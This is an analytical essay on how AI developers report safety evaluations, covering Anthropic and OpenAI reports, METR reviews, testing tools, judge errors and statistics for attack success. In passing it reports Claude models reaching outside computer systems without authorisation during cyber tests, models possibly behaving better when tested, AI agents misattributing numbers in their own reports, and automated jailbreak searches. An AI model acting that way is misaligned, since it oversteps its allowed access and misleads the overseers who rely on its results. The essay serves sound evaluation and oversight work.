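- Anthropic's alignment tests suggest that it is unlikely.

None of the four arguments is as strong as the "very unlikely" in Claim 3. The claim could still be justified, because several moderate arguments can add up to a strong one, but only if they could not all be wrong for the same reason. In an invented example, a reader starts with even odds that a model is misaligned, and each of four pieces of evidence is three times as likely if the model is safe as if it is misaligned. If the pieces are independent, the odds become 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 to 1 in favour of safety, and the chance of misalignment falls to about 1.2%. If all four depend on one shared assumption, they count as a single piece, and the chance is still 25%.

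A model that recognises tests and behaves better during them could weaken several of the arguments. Anthropic warns in the chapter's limitations section that such awareness may be more common than it believes. It lists three other limitations: models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, relevant abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as models get larger, and some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than expected. These admissions are useful because a reader can match most of them to a particular claim.

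All four limitations concern the models, but one of the most serious disclosures in the report was the lapse in the company's own biological weapons filters on contractors' conversations. This appeared in the chapter on chemical and biological weapons, and The Next Web noted that most news coverage led instead with the change in the misalignment rating from "very low" in February to "low" in August. Few people may notice an important disclosure in a report this long.

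Between February and August, Anthropic changed its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Differences between the two Risk Reports' conclusions on these topics may therefore reflect changes in the thresholds, the models, or both.

The misalignment chapter also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. The review could catch an unclear passage or a gap in the reasoning, but it isn't independent evidence, because the chapter assesses Claude models.

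### Redactions

The public August report is redacted, and METR received a private version. Anthropic explained its general approach to redaction in a separate report on sabotage risks from Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026. From that report, Anthropic removed passages that would have directly increased the risk of misuse or revealed commercially sensitive information without enough benefit to the public. Its internal Stress-Testing Team and technical employees more broadly could read the removed text, and the company planned to show it to some outside reviewers.

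Under the commercial reason, Anthropic itself judges how much the public would benefit from its information. From the general explanation alone, a reader can't tell which reason applies to which gap. In the contents list of the February Risk Report, Anthropic replaced the title of one appendix with "[Appendix redacted]", so the list doesn't show the appendix's subject. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers saw five passages that were missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

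Despite these gaps, Anthropic disclosed a lot that it could have withheld. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) writes that he had been sceptical of periodic risk reports but changed his mind after reading the August one. He found some of the new information alarming but considered the report moderately good news overall, provided that Anthropic was not "silently omitting the worst of it". Readers can't tell from the public report alone whether Anthropic did so.

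### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI publishes shorter documents and more of them. It describes its Deployment Safety Hub as a place for test results, the risks it measures and the steps it takes to improve safety. In autumn 2026, the list of updates included system cards for GPT-6 Cyber and an image generator, an addendum that added GPT-6.1 Terra to the GPT-6 Astra card, and an addendum for an October update to GPT-6 Luna. Readers can easily see what changed at each launch, but they may need two or three documents to understand one model. For example, OpenAI's August update to GPT-5.6 refers to the original card for a description of the safeguards.

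The original GPT-5.6 card has a change log and a numbered list of the six most important things to know, so it is quicker to use than a book-length report. Much like Anthropic, OpenAI uses formal levels to connect results to safeguards. Under its Preparedness Framework, it treats all three GPT-5.6 models as "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but not in AI self-improvement, and then adapts the safeguards to each model.

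The August update is specific about the reasoning settings used in testing. OpenAI ran its safety tests, such as those for prohibited content and mental health, at the product's lowest reasoning settings, where the model reasons least before answering. It ran the capability tests at the highest setting. The company's reasons are sensible, since most people use the low settings and the high ones show the most the model can do. But an operator who plans to run the model at the highest setting can't assume that the prohibited-content results still apply.

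Other results are harder to use. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as Sol, another OpenAI model. That is an improvement, but without the counts, readers can't tell whether flags fell from 1,000 to 500 or from ten to five. OpenAI also said it had added monitoring for misaligned behaviour wherever outside customers' copies of Astra use tools, which uses significant computing power. This release decision is more concrete than many in such reports.

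In *GPT 5.5* (thezvi), Mowshowitz called the system card for an earlier model "stingy" after reading two much longer Anthropic cards. He made a similar complaint in late 2025 in the newsletter post *Claude Opus 4.5* (thezvi), where he described Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro as a brief overview in which the company often said it had learned a lot from a test without giving the results. He found several cases of the same omission in Anthropic's card for Opus 4.5, which was about 150 pages long. The longer card gave readers more evidence on many topics, but Anthropic still withheld some results.

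### Three reports measured against STREAM

Reed and colleagues compared reports from spring 2025 more systematically. They used the STREAM reporting standard to check every chemical or biological benchmark in the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two analysts independently assessed most of the tests. All three authors then discussed the disagreements, occasionally settling one by majority vote, and sent their assessments to the companies for comment.

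Some of STREAM's 28 criteria are alternatives, so at most 23 apply to any one test. Sixteen of the 23 were partly met by at least one report, and eight were fully met by at least one. No single report came close to those totals.

OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for a test of laboratory protocols but only eight of 22 for a set of longer questions about biological risk. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google's was five of 19. The counts give important and minor omissions equal weight, so they are more useful for identifying gaps than for ranking the companies.

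The reports often had different gaps. All three companies used a version of the same virology test, but only Google gave labelled confidence intervals. OpenAI and Anthropic gave scores for human experts. Google did not, and compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with its own earlier models, which showed that the model had improved but not whether it had reached a worrying level. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores to Google's six results, the model was ahead of the experts on three and plausibly level with them on the other three. The experts had taken a harder version of the virology test than the model, so that comparison probably overstates how well the model did against them.

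None of the reports met the other seven criteria. None included an example question, full details of how testers tried to draw out the model's abilities, or concrete conditions that would disprove the company's conclusion. Secrecy is a weak excuse for at least two of these omissions, since a redacted example question would have been enough and the disproving conditions need not reveal anything dangerous.

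The comparison probably makes the industry look better than it was, because Reed and colleagues chose companies that already published unusually detailed reports. Some other developers had published no report on their leading model, or too little to compare. On the other hand, the three companies wrote their reports before STREAM existed, so they could not have written them to meet its criteria. Tegan McCaslin, one of STREAM's main authors, also worked on the comparison.

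For its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute gathers companies' public documents and survey answers, and a panel of outside experts assigns letter grades. In the July 2025 edition, Anthropic had the highest overall grade of seven companies, a C+. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported substantial testing for dangerous abilities linked to large-scale harm. The institute is also an advocate, and organised the 2023 open letter that called for a pause in training the most powerful models. Its grades therefore partly reflect its own view of what companies should be doing, though it is easier to check which tests a company published.

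OpenAI's disclosure of its reasoning settings and Anthropic's list of limitations suggest that parts of public reporting had improved by the summer of 2026. But these two examples aren't enough to show how far the companies have closed the gaps that Reed and colleagues found.

### The Evaluation Cards audit

In the largest audit, Reuel and colleagues applied their Evaluation Cards system to public results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, with contributions from 30 organisations. The audit covers AI benchmarks in general, including mathematics and coding, so its percentages are not specific to safety tests.

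| Measure | Finding |
|---|---|
| Results without at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test | 96.5% |
| Median completeness of a benchmark's documentation | 10.7% |
| Model and benchmark pairs with results from only one party | 98.2% |
| Groups of results from several organisations in which scores differed by more than 5% of the scale | 51.9% |

A completeness of 10.7% is equivalent to about three complete fields out of 28. It may be more worrying that only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of pairs. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their results differed noticeably about half the time. The differences may come from legitimate choices of settings, and the few benchmarks that several organisations use may not be typical, so this doesn't mean that half of all the other scores are wrong.

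Developers recorded less than third parties did about how they ran their tests. When Reuel and colleagues compared developers' reports with matching third-party reports, developers had filled in 0.0% of the basic settings and third parties had filled in 16.6%. Developers presumably know their own settings, so they could close this gap with little effort.

The audit may overstate how much information is missing. Evaluation Cards draws on existing databases and on software that extracts details from papers and web pages. If a developer gives a setting on page 140 of a system card and nobody transfers it to a database, the audit can count it as missing. That setting is almost as good as missing for someone comparing hundreds of models, but not for someone reading the system card itself.

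### Should developers assess themselves?

Developers know their models best and can run tests that few outsiders can. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic used a version with reduced safety training to measure how well the model could plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign. That version was more capable at this than Opus 5 and slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1. An outside tester with only the public model might have got refusals and underestimated its ability. Developers also have records of how their staff use a model and can search millions of conversations for a problem. The contractor filter failure would have been very hard to discover from outside.

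The developer chooses which tests to run, which results to publish and which passages to redact, and it earns money from releasing the model. Even an honest company can fail to check where a problem lies, as Anthropic did in the summer of 2026.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. Anthropic found the incidents by using an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts. In a follow-up letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained that the company had not fully answered several questions, including whether it could confirm that there were no other incidents.

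Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The earlier search had missed the set of transcripts containing it, which staff noticed in August while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that a simpler scan had flagged, and found no further cases of similar or greater severity.

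This case supports both internal and outside review. Few outsiders could search 481 million private transcripts, and Anthropic published its own mistake. But the company found the missing transcripts only while preparing to show its records to someone else, so outside scrutiny was useful even though METR did not discover the fourth incident itself.

METR published three assessments of Anthropic's work in less than seven weeks that autumn, each with different access and different rules for publication.

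| Assessment in 2026 | METR's access | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 before release, 22 September | Ten business days of testing through the programming interface, with five tasks | Could review and edit METR's summary, which METR then approved |
| Misalignment section of the August Risk Report, 20 October | The internal report only | Could veto publication or redact any part, but made no redactions |
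| Automated research section of the same report, 5 November | The private report and extensive other non-public data | Could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so |

METR's assessment of Opus 5.5 was unpaid and examined whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. Anthropic wrote in the system card that external testing was consistent with its own conclusion about this ability. METR (2026) stated that it had not tried to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies or to assess the model's alignment. It is therefore accurate to describe the model as "tested by METR", but readers can't tell from that description whether METR considered it safe to release.

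*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the work for the October review as relatively lightweight. The reviewers changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's publication review. That is reassuring in this case, but a company with a veto could in principle block an unfavourable review, and readers might never hear of it. The reviewers expected different terms in future.

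Outside reviews can also lead to better reports. METR (2026) examined an unredacted copy of the February sabotage report, then received a revised version on 3 March and expected Anthropic to update the public text to match. The timing suggests METR's comments led to the revision, though Anthropic may have had other reasons for some of the changes.

The November review is the strongest evidence of the three because METR had far more access. METR could also tell readers whether any important finding depended on redacted information. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. The two judgements are compatible because an early warning should come before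 the danger. The disagreement about the threshold matters to anyone who relies on Anthropic to notice when it has crossed its own thresholds, and much of the evidence needed to settle it is not public.

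## How does software turn test results into a report?

A testing tool sends prompts to a model, labels the responses, counts the labels and turns the counts into tables, charts and sentences. Most of these steps are simple, but a mistake in any of them can change the conclusion without producing an error message. Two tools with published designs, TrustVis and DeepSafe, show how the steps fit together. Sun and colleagues used TrustVis to attack Llama 2 7B. DeepSafe comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory, and *DeepSight* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes it alongside DeepScan, a companion tool that examines models' internals for the causes of failures.

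| Step | TrustVis | DeepSafe |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | The user picks a model, prompts and settings on a web page | The user lists the model, prompts, judge and output folder in one text file |
| Running the prompts | The model responds to each prompt | The tool sends prompts in batches, saves the responses and can resume after an interruption |
| Judging | Three judge models vote | A benchmark's own script, a keyword rule or a judge model |
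| Hazard categories | A rule converts the labels of two prompt sets into 11 MLCommons categories | In a user's own prompt set, each prompt has a category field |
| Aggregation | Share of safe responses in each category | Rates and other scores for each benchmark |
| Charts and text | Statistics, distribution and suggestion views | A readable report with summary tables and the settings |
| Saved record | Not described | A structured file (JSON) that other programs can read |

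### From settings to labels

Sun and colleagues designed TrustVis for people who don't write code. They count four clicks from uploading a model to viewing the report. DeepSafe takes all its settings from one file, so another team can repeat an assessment by running the same file. DeepSafe had over 20 safety benchmarks in February 2026, and AI45Lab now advertises more than 25 on its instructions page, *DeepSafe*.

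DeepSafe scores these benchmarks in different ways. For some, such as HarmBench, it runs the benchmark's official scoring script, which keeps the score comparable with other people's results. For others, it searches for keywords or uses a judge model such as ProGuard, which was trained on 87,000 safety examples. Two rows of one report can therefore come from different judges, so a model may look worse on privacy than on violence only because the privacy judge is stricter.

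TrustVis judges responses with the same three models throughout: Llama Guard and Llama Guard 2, which are language models trained to recognise harmful content, and a modified Longformer, a model for long texts. It counts a response as unsafe if at least two of the three label it unsafe. On Vicuna-7b's responses, Sun and colleagues report 98.72% accuracy for the majority vote and 97.55% for the Longformer alone.

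TrustVis then repeatedly attacks the prompts that drew safe responses. A method called AutoDAN automatically alters each prompt, and the same three judges label each new response.

Small judging errors can add up over many attempts. Suppose the vote wrongly labels 1% of safe responses as unsafe, independently each time. If 20 attempts all produce safe responses, the chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. A judge that is accurate enough for single responses may therefore be too unreliable for a search that stops at the first response labeled unsafe. A person should read the final response before the tool records a successful attack.

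### Counting by category

The software aggregates thousands of labels into a few rates. The following pseudocode shows how a tool with several judges does this, and marks the two places where errors are most likely.

```
for each planned test:
    category = category_map[test.original_label]   # A: wrong category
    planned[category] += 1
    verdict = majority_vote(test)
    if verdict is missing:
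        unscored[category] += 1                    # B: lost denominator
    else:
        scored[category] += 1
        if verdict is "unsafe":
            unsafe[category] += 1

for each category:
    if scored[category] == 0:
        report "no result"
    else:
        report unsafe / scored
    report unsafe, scored, unscored and planned
```

At point A, the software looks up each prompt's original label in a conversion table. TrustVis needs this table because its two prompt sets, Do-Not-Answer and ALERT, use different categories. In an invented example, a model responds unsafely to 5 of 100 privacy prompts and 20 of 100 fraud prompts. If an error in the table assigns the fraud prompts to the privacy category, the reported privacy rate rises from 5% to 12.5% and fraud disappears from the report. The overall rate is 12.5% either way, so checking it wouldn't reveal the error. The developer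 would probably work on privacy instead of fraud, which is the worse problem.

Even with a correct mapping, a count of successful attacks can mislead if the number of prompts tested is left out. Sun and colleagues concluded that Llama 2 7B was particularly vulnerable in violent and non-violent crime because these categories had the most successful attacks, but they also contained 511 of the 520 prompts. The attacks succeeded on 67% of the violent crime prompts and 66% of the non-violent ones, almost the same as the overall rate, and on all nine prompts in the other categories. Nine prompts are too few to show that the model is more vulnerable in those categories, but the results don't support the claim that it is especially vulnerable in the two crime categories. Sun and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance and plan to address it with a finer classification rule.

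The same results show zero successful attacks on privacy and zero privacy prompts that withstood attack, because the test included no privacy prompts. A bar chart of successful attacks would make privacy look like the model's safest category.

At point B, a test has no verdict, perhaps because the connection failed or the judge didn't respond. If the program counts only the verdicts it receives, the rate leaves out these tests. Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, found this problem when assessing their small Brazilian Portuguese model. Their judge, Claude, refused to score two of the six safety questions in one benchmark, whatever the tested model had answered. Claude's programming interface returns a refusal as a normal response, so the software detected no error and averaged the other four scores. This had also happened in eight earlier result files. The team changed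 its reports to show the number of scored items beside each average and the number of times the judge refused.

Unscored tests are unlikely to be a random sample, since a judge may well refuse to score the most dangerous material. Suppose a tool sends 200 self-harm prompts, the judge scores 150 of the responses, and 6 of those are unsafe, a rate of 4%. The rate for all 200 would be 3% if the 50 unscored responses were all safe and 28% if they were all unsafe. A developer who sees only the 4% can't know that the range is so wide.

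There is no single correct way to count empty responses, disputed responses and connection failures, so the report has to state its rule. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese-language benchmark, counts three empty responses as safe refusals. It leaves disputed responses out of the unsafe rate but includes them in the denominator of the refusal rate. In *EviSafe* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images, the software keeps unresolved connection failures in separate files and reduces the stated sample size accordingly.

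The denominator of a score can also shrink before testing starts, if the run is set up to use only part of the benchmark. DeepSafe has an optional limit on the number of prompts, intended for quick trials, and one of AI45Lab's example configurations uses a file whose name suggests a sample of 100. Someone who copies the example and forgets to change it could get a report that looks complete but covers only a small part of the benchmark. Printing the planned number of prompts beside the benchmark's full size would make this obvious.

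### When a model draws the charts

A tool with fixed chart code draws the same kind of chart every time, so its developers can check the code once and reuse it. If a language model builds the dashboard (an interactive page of charts) instead, somebody has to check each result because the model writes new code each time.

*DashArena* (Wang and Deng, 2026) tested how well seven models do this. Each model received a description of the analysis and the structure of the data, and had to write a complete web page. It then wrote a list of actions to demonstrate the page, such as choosing a filter or clicking a chart. A program opened the page in a browser and carried out the actions. A page counted as rendered if it loaded its data without an error and wasn't blank. It counted as replayed if every action also worked.

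Across 120 tasks, GPT-5.5 had the highest render and replay rates, at 85.8% and 73.3%, and Kimi K2.7 Code had the lowest, at 63.3% and 47.5%. A dashboard's appearance was a poor guide to its reliability, as GLM-5.2 ranked second among the models when an AI judge compared dashboard quality, but about a quarter of its pages failed to render.

The more worrying errors were on pages that seemed to work. Wang and Deng inspected 30 dashboards that had loaded and replayed cleanly, and found defects in 21. In seven of these, the main problem was in how the page calculated or connected its data. One dashboard displayed a false value because it counted a comparison group as zero after a filter had removed it. In a safety dashboard, the same bug could show no self-harm failures when a filter had hidden the self-harm results.

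The models had to write each page and its demonstration in a single conversation. Newer models, and coding agents that can open a page and repair it, would probably produce more pages that load. They might not fix the hidden errors, since an agent that checks only whether a page loads would miss them too.

People don't reliably catch such mistakes either. In *Vibe Visualizing*, Lee, Ward and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people with no training in charts or data analysis to explore data about films or cars with ChatGPT. ChatGPT produced 178 charts in 60 sessions. The researchers judged 22 unusable and another 20 barely usable, but ChatGPT identified none of the 42 as a problem. In 30 cases it suggested an improvement but presented it as optional. Fifty charts had truncated axes, which can make small differences look large. The participants tried to verify the data only three times, although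 several said they didn't fully trust ChatGPT.

Two participants got line charts of film budgets and earnings that were almost identical except that the trends ran in opposite directions. ChatGPT had plotted the yearly average for one participant and the yearly total for the other. The same problem could easily occur with safety results. If a model gives 10 unsafe responses to 1,000 prompts in May and 20 to 4,000 prompts in June, the total has doubled while the rate has halved. An operator who sees only the rising total might reject a model that has improved.

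The study was small, and most participants were students. Staff who run safety tests are probably better at spotting a bad chart, but many readers of safety reports have no more training than these participants.

### Text from templates, models and people

The sentences in a generated report can come from a template, a language model or a person. These sources tend to produce different errors, so a report should show which one produced each passage.

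A template is a fixed sentence with blanks for the results. Errors typically occur when the wording doesn't suit the number in the blank. The sample TrustVis page that Sun and colleagues published appears to use templates. It gives the share of unsafe responses as "0.04%", but 42 of 941 is about 4.5%. The code probably added a percent sign to the fraction 0.04. The page also advises the developer to apply stricter filters and consider more training data for privacy. This advice doesn't draw on any of the failed responses, so it would fit hate or self-harm equally well if the category name were changed. A template error recurs in every report, but a programmer can fix it for all of them with one correction.

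A language model can write a more specific summary. The testing toolkit *TrustGen*, for example, puts a model-written comparison of the tested models beside the calculated scores and examples of errors. The typical error in such text is a real number that is misattributed. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) examined papers that AI agents had written about their own experiments. Human checkers compared numerical claims from 18 papers with the agents' files and found 53 claims without proper support. Only six of the numbers had no source in the files. The other 47 came from a different experiment, measure or run. For example, some agents had reported a single run's result as an average of several runs, or a baseline's score as the new method's score.

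In a safety report, such an error might be a sentence about this month's model that gives the privacy rate of last month's model. The number looks plausible and appears in the log, so searching the log for it is a very weak check. Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested a program that accepted any number found somewhere in the files, and it accepted 87% of the unsupported claims in one sample and 95% in another.

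Even when few claims are wrong, many documents can contain an error. *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026) covers 77,272 claims by four AI agents. Checkers refuted between 1.2% and 1.8% of each agent's claims. Codex, the agent with the highest rate, made about 63 claims per memo, so its memos contained just over one refuted claim on average. Most of its refuted claims were wrong numbers. Investment memos differ from safety reports, but a long safety report also contains dozens of figures, and an operator may rely on one that is wrong.

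People make copying mistakes and read too much into results. Sun and colleagues report 117 successful attacks in the violent crime category in their text but 126 in a table, and only 126 fits the total of 350. The table also gives an overall mean of 8.0 attempts and a median of 20.4. In the two categories that contain nearly all the prompts, the means are about 20 and the medians are 7 and 8, so someone almost certainly swapped the overall mean and median.

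Misinterpreting a result is more serious because it can lead a developer to fix the wrong thing. Sun and colleagues report a "true unsafe rate", the share of responses the judges labelled unsafe that people also considered unsafe. For Vicuna-7b's specialised advice it was 37.5%, which means people disagreed with most of the judges' unsafe labels. Sun and colleagues concluded that the model struggled with this kind of content, but the low rate is evidence of a weakness in the judges, and the model may be safer in this category than its score suggests.

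The *DeepSight* paper also offers an explanation that its scores don't support. Models that reason before answering scored 0.63 on one category of attacks, while other models scored 0.69. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the extra computation, which they say makes the models respond less efficiently when a threat needs rapid interception. The scores measure how often responses were safe, not how fast they were, so this explanation should have been presented as a guess or left out.

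### Checks for a generated report

These errors suggest a set of checks that a developer can mostly automate.

| Check | Errors it can catch |
|---|---|
| Confirm that scored and unscored tests add up to the planned number in every category | Lost tests and accidental sample limits |
| Have a person read random prompts from each category | Wrong category mapping |
| Recompute every figure in the text, tables and charts from the log | Wrong units, copying mistakes and faulty calculations |
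| Compare plotted values with the recomputed table, and mark untested categories as missing | False zeros and totals mistaken for rates |
| Link every claim to its calculation and the relevant transcripts | Real numbers from the wrong model or run |
| Run the whole tool on a small invented log with known answers | Template and code errors |

The recomputation should use separate code, since rerunning a faulty program will give the same faulty number. The invented log should include awkward cases, such as a judge's refusal, an empty response and a category with no tests. Comparing the TrustVis page with the right answer for a case with 42 unsafe responses out of 941 would have revealed the misplaced percent sign.

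Links make checking faster, but someone still has to follow them. DataSTORM, a system that writes reports from databases, attaches a database query to its claims. In *DataSTORM* (2026), one of the system's developers checked 50 numerical claims against the tables that the queries returned. None of the queries was substantively wrong, but 10% of the claims didn't match their tables. It is safest for the software to insert each number directly from the calculation and for the language model to write only the words around it.

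A report can't rely only on a model's own description of its sources. *Chart-Supported or Model-Supplied?* (2026) examined claims that models had labelled as coming directly from a chart and found that 77.5% of the numbers matched the reference data. Some of the other numbers may have been correct after filtering or averaging, but readers couldn't tell which from the label alone.

Software can help trace claims back to the result files. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that finds a claim's number in these files and counts how many words the text around the number shares with its label in the file. It then tries ten slightly different numbers. If one of these fits as well as the original, the match may be a coincidence, and the checker doesn't certify the claim. Human reviewers agreed with 78 of its 85 certifications.

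The checker certified only about a quarter of all claims, but most of the rest were also traceable. People should therefore review uncertified claims without treating the missing certificate as evidence of an error. A language model given the same evidence recognised far more of the traceable claims but also accepted 36% of the unsupported ones. Among claims the researchers hadn't used for tuning, 51 of the 52 that both methods accepted were traceable. A safety team could accept the claims that both methods accept and have people check the rest. *How Data Narratives Go Wrong* (2026) similarly advises that language models should support human verification without replacing it.

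All of these checks depend on the saved record. For each test, the record should contain the prompt, the full response, the original and converted categories, every judge's label, the final verdict and any error. It should also include the settings, the model version and the time of the run. With only the final rates, a reader can redraw a chart but can't check whether the rates are right.

A full record can also help correct published reports. After Menezes and colleagues noticed their judge's refusals, they searched the project's old judging files for the same response and found all eight affected files. They then corrected the published results to show how many questions the judge had scored.

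## How far can the numbers in a report be trusted?

The sample TrustVis dashboard that Sun and colleagues published shows the misprinted rate of 0.04% with a 5% threshold and a verdict that the model is safe. The misprint makes the model appear to pass easily, at less than a hundredth of the limit. The real rate is 4.46% (42 of 941 responses), only just below the limit, and another sample of prompts could easily have produced a rate above it.

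### Sampling error

A confidence interval shows how large this sampling error could be. The Wilson interval suits safety tests because it still works when failures are rare. Its lower and upper ends are:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of responses, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For the dashboard, the working is:

- p = 42 ÷ 941 = 0.04463
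- z²/n = 3.84 ÷ 941 = 0.00408
- midpoint = (0.04463 + 0.00204) ÷ 1.00408 = 0.04648
- half-width = 1.96 × √(0.0000453 + 0.0000011) ÷ 1.00408 = 0.01330
- interval = 0.04648 ± 0.01330, or about 3.3% to 6.0%

The 5% threshold lies inside this range, so the data aren't enough to tell whether the model passes. If the observed rate stayed at 4.46%, the testers would need about 6,300 responses for the upper end of the range to fall below 5%.

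The "95%" means that if testers drew many new samples of prompts and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. A simpler textbook formula, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), gives a similar interval for the dashboard (3.1% to 5.8%) but fails when there are no unsafe responses. For 0 unsafe responses out of 100, it gives an interval from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that the model never responds unsafely, while the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 3.7%.

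Both formulas assume that each prompt is drawn independently from the requests the tester cares about. Many prompt sets contain several versions of the same question, which makes the sample less informative than its size suggests. If the 941 prompts consisted of about 470 pairs of near-duplicates, the interval would widen to about 2.9–6.7%.

The result of a very large test can also depend on a small number of failures. The body of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the counts behind the claim that Astra received roughly half as many serious misalignment flags as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra received 34 flags and Sol received 73 in 54,218 tasks. Treating the two sets of flags as independent gives a 95% interval of about 30% to 69% for the reduction. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the whole improvement, but "half" is a rough estimate.

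Small differences are also easy to misread. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic describes the model's election results as slightly lower than those of Claude Opus 5 "but within the margin of error". The data are compatible with no decline, but they may also be compatible with a decline large enough to matter to an operator. Readers would need the confidence interval to see how large the decline could be.

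### Errors by the judge

A larger sample reduces sampling error but does nothing about a judge that makes the same mistake repeatedly. Two numbers describe such a judge. Sensitivity is the share of truly unsafe responses that it labels unsafe, and specificity is the share of safe responses that it labels safe. The observed rate mixes correct labels with false alarms:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

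Solving this for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the dashboard's judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98, the corrected rate is (0.0446 + 0.98 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.0246 ÷ 0.88, or about 2.8%. That means about 26 of the 941 responses are actually unsafe. The judge correctly flags about 24 of them and wrongly flags 2% of the roughly 915 safe responses, or about 18, for a total of 42.

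False alarms matter a lot because safe responses are far more common than unsafe ones. The table shows the correction for four invented judges. The intervals include sampling error but not uncertainty in the judges' error rates.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected rate | 95% interval | Verdict at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.5% | 3.3% to 6.0% | Undecided |
| 0.90 | 0.98 | 2.8% | 1.5% to 4.5% | Pass |
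| 0.90 | 0.99 | 3.9% | 2.6% to 5.6% | Undecided |
| 0.70 | 0.99 | 5.0% | 3.4% to 7.2% | Undecided |

A difference of one percentage point in specificity can change the verdict, and testers rarely know specificity that precisely. Suppose people review 200 safe responses and find that the judge wrongly flagged four. The estimated specificity is 98%, but the 95% interval for the false alarm rate runs from 0.8% to 5.0%. With a sensitivity of 0.90, the corrected rate would be 4.1% at the low end of that interval, while at the high end false alarms alone would account for all 42 flags. A correction based on a small check of the judge can therefore be less reliable than it looks, so a report should include the uncorrected rate beside it.

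The "true unsafe rate" of 37.5% for Vicuna-7b's specialised advice is the judges' precision, meaning the share of their unsafe labels that people confirmed. Sun and colleagues misread it as a weakness of the model. To assess the model, a reader has to multiply the precision by the share of responses that the judges flagged.

| Model and category | Flagged by judges | Confirmed by people | Confirmed share of all responses |
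|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7b, specialised advice | 1.4% | 37.5% | 0.5% |
| GPT-3.5, specialised advice | 1.4% | 75.0% | 1.05% |
| Vicuna-7b, privacy | 7.7% | 82.2% | 6.3% |
| Vicuna-7b, violent crimes | 5.0% | 100.0% | 5.0% |

On specialised advice, the judges flagged the same share of responses from both models, but people confirmed twice as many of the flags for GPT-3.5 as for Vicuna-7b. Vicuna-7b's lower "true unsafe rate" therefore suggests, if anything, that it is the safer model here. This is weak evidence, because the rate leaves out unsafe responses that the judges missed. Sun and colleagues also don't say how many flags people checked, so the 37.5% could mean three confirmed flags out of only eight.

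Precision also tends to fall as a model gets safer, because false alarms make up a growing share of the flags. With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98, precision is about 56% when 2.8% of responses are truly unsafe and about 18% when only 0.5% are. A developer who treated a low "true unsafe rate" as a fault in the model could retrain it when the rate had fallen because the model had become safer.

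Overall accuracy isn't a good substitute for sensitivity and specificity. If 2.8% of responses are unsafe, a judge that labels everything safe is 97.2% accurate but misses every unsafe response. A report should therefore give both sensitivity and specificity, with the number of responses that people checked for each.

### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If every attempt has the same chance p of success, and no attempt affects another, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

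1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attack attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, at least one attempt succeeds in about 18% of series of 10 attempts and 87% of series of 100. The same model's attack success rate could therefore be accurately reported as 2%, 18% or 87%, depending on whether the rate is calculated per attempt, per series of 10 or per series of 100.

In practice, attempts are rarely independent. Some requests are much easier to get past a model than others, so repeated failure suggests that the next attempt will probably fail too. Suppose 80% of requests never succeed and the other 20% succeed one time in ten. The average success rate for a single attempt is still 2%, but the chance of at least one success is only 13% in 10 attempts at the same request and 20% in 100. If the model's settings make it give the same response every time, repeating a prompt achieves nothing. But a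 skilled attacker learns from each refusal, so later attempts may have a better chance.

Competition figures on Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public website of safety test results, show how much the chance of success can vary between attempts. Participants sent 5.7 million messages, each counted as an attempt, and 157,308 (2.8%) succeeded. If every message had an independent 2.8% chance of success, almost everyone who sent 200 messages would have succeeded at least once. Participants averaged more than 1,200 messages each, yet only 1,179 of the 4,508 ever succeeded. Some of the others may have sent just a few messages, but differences in skill and choice of target probably explain a good part of the gap.

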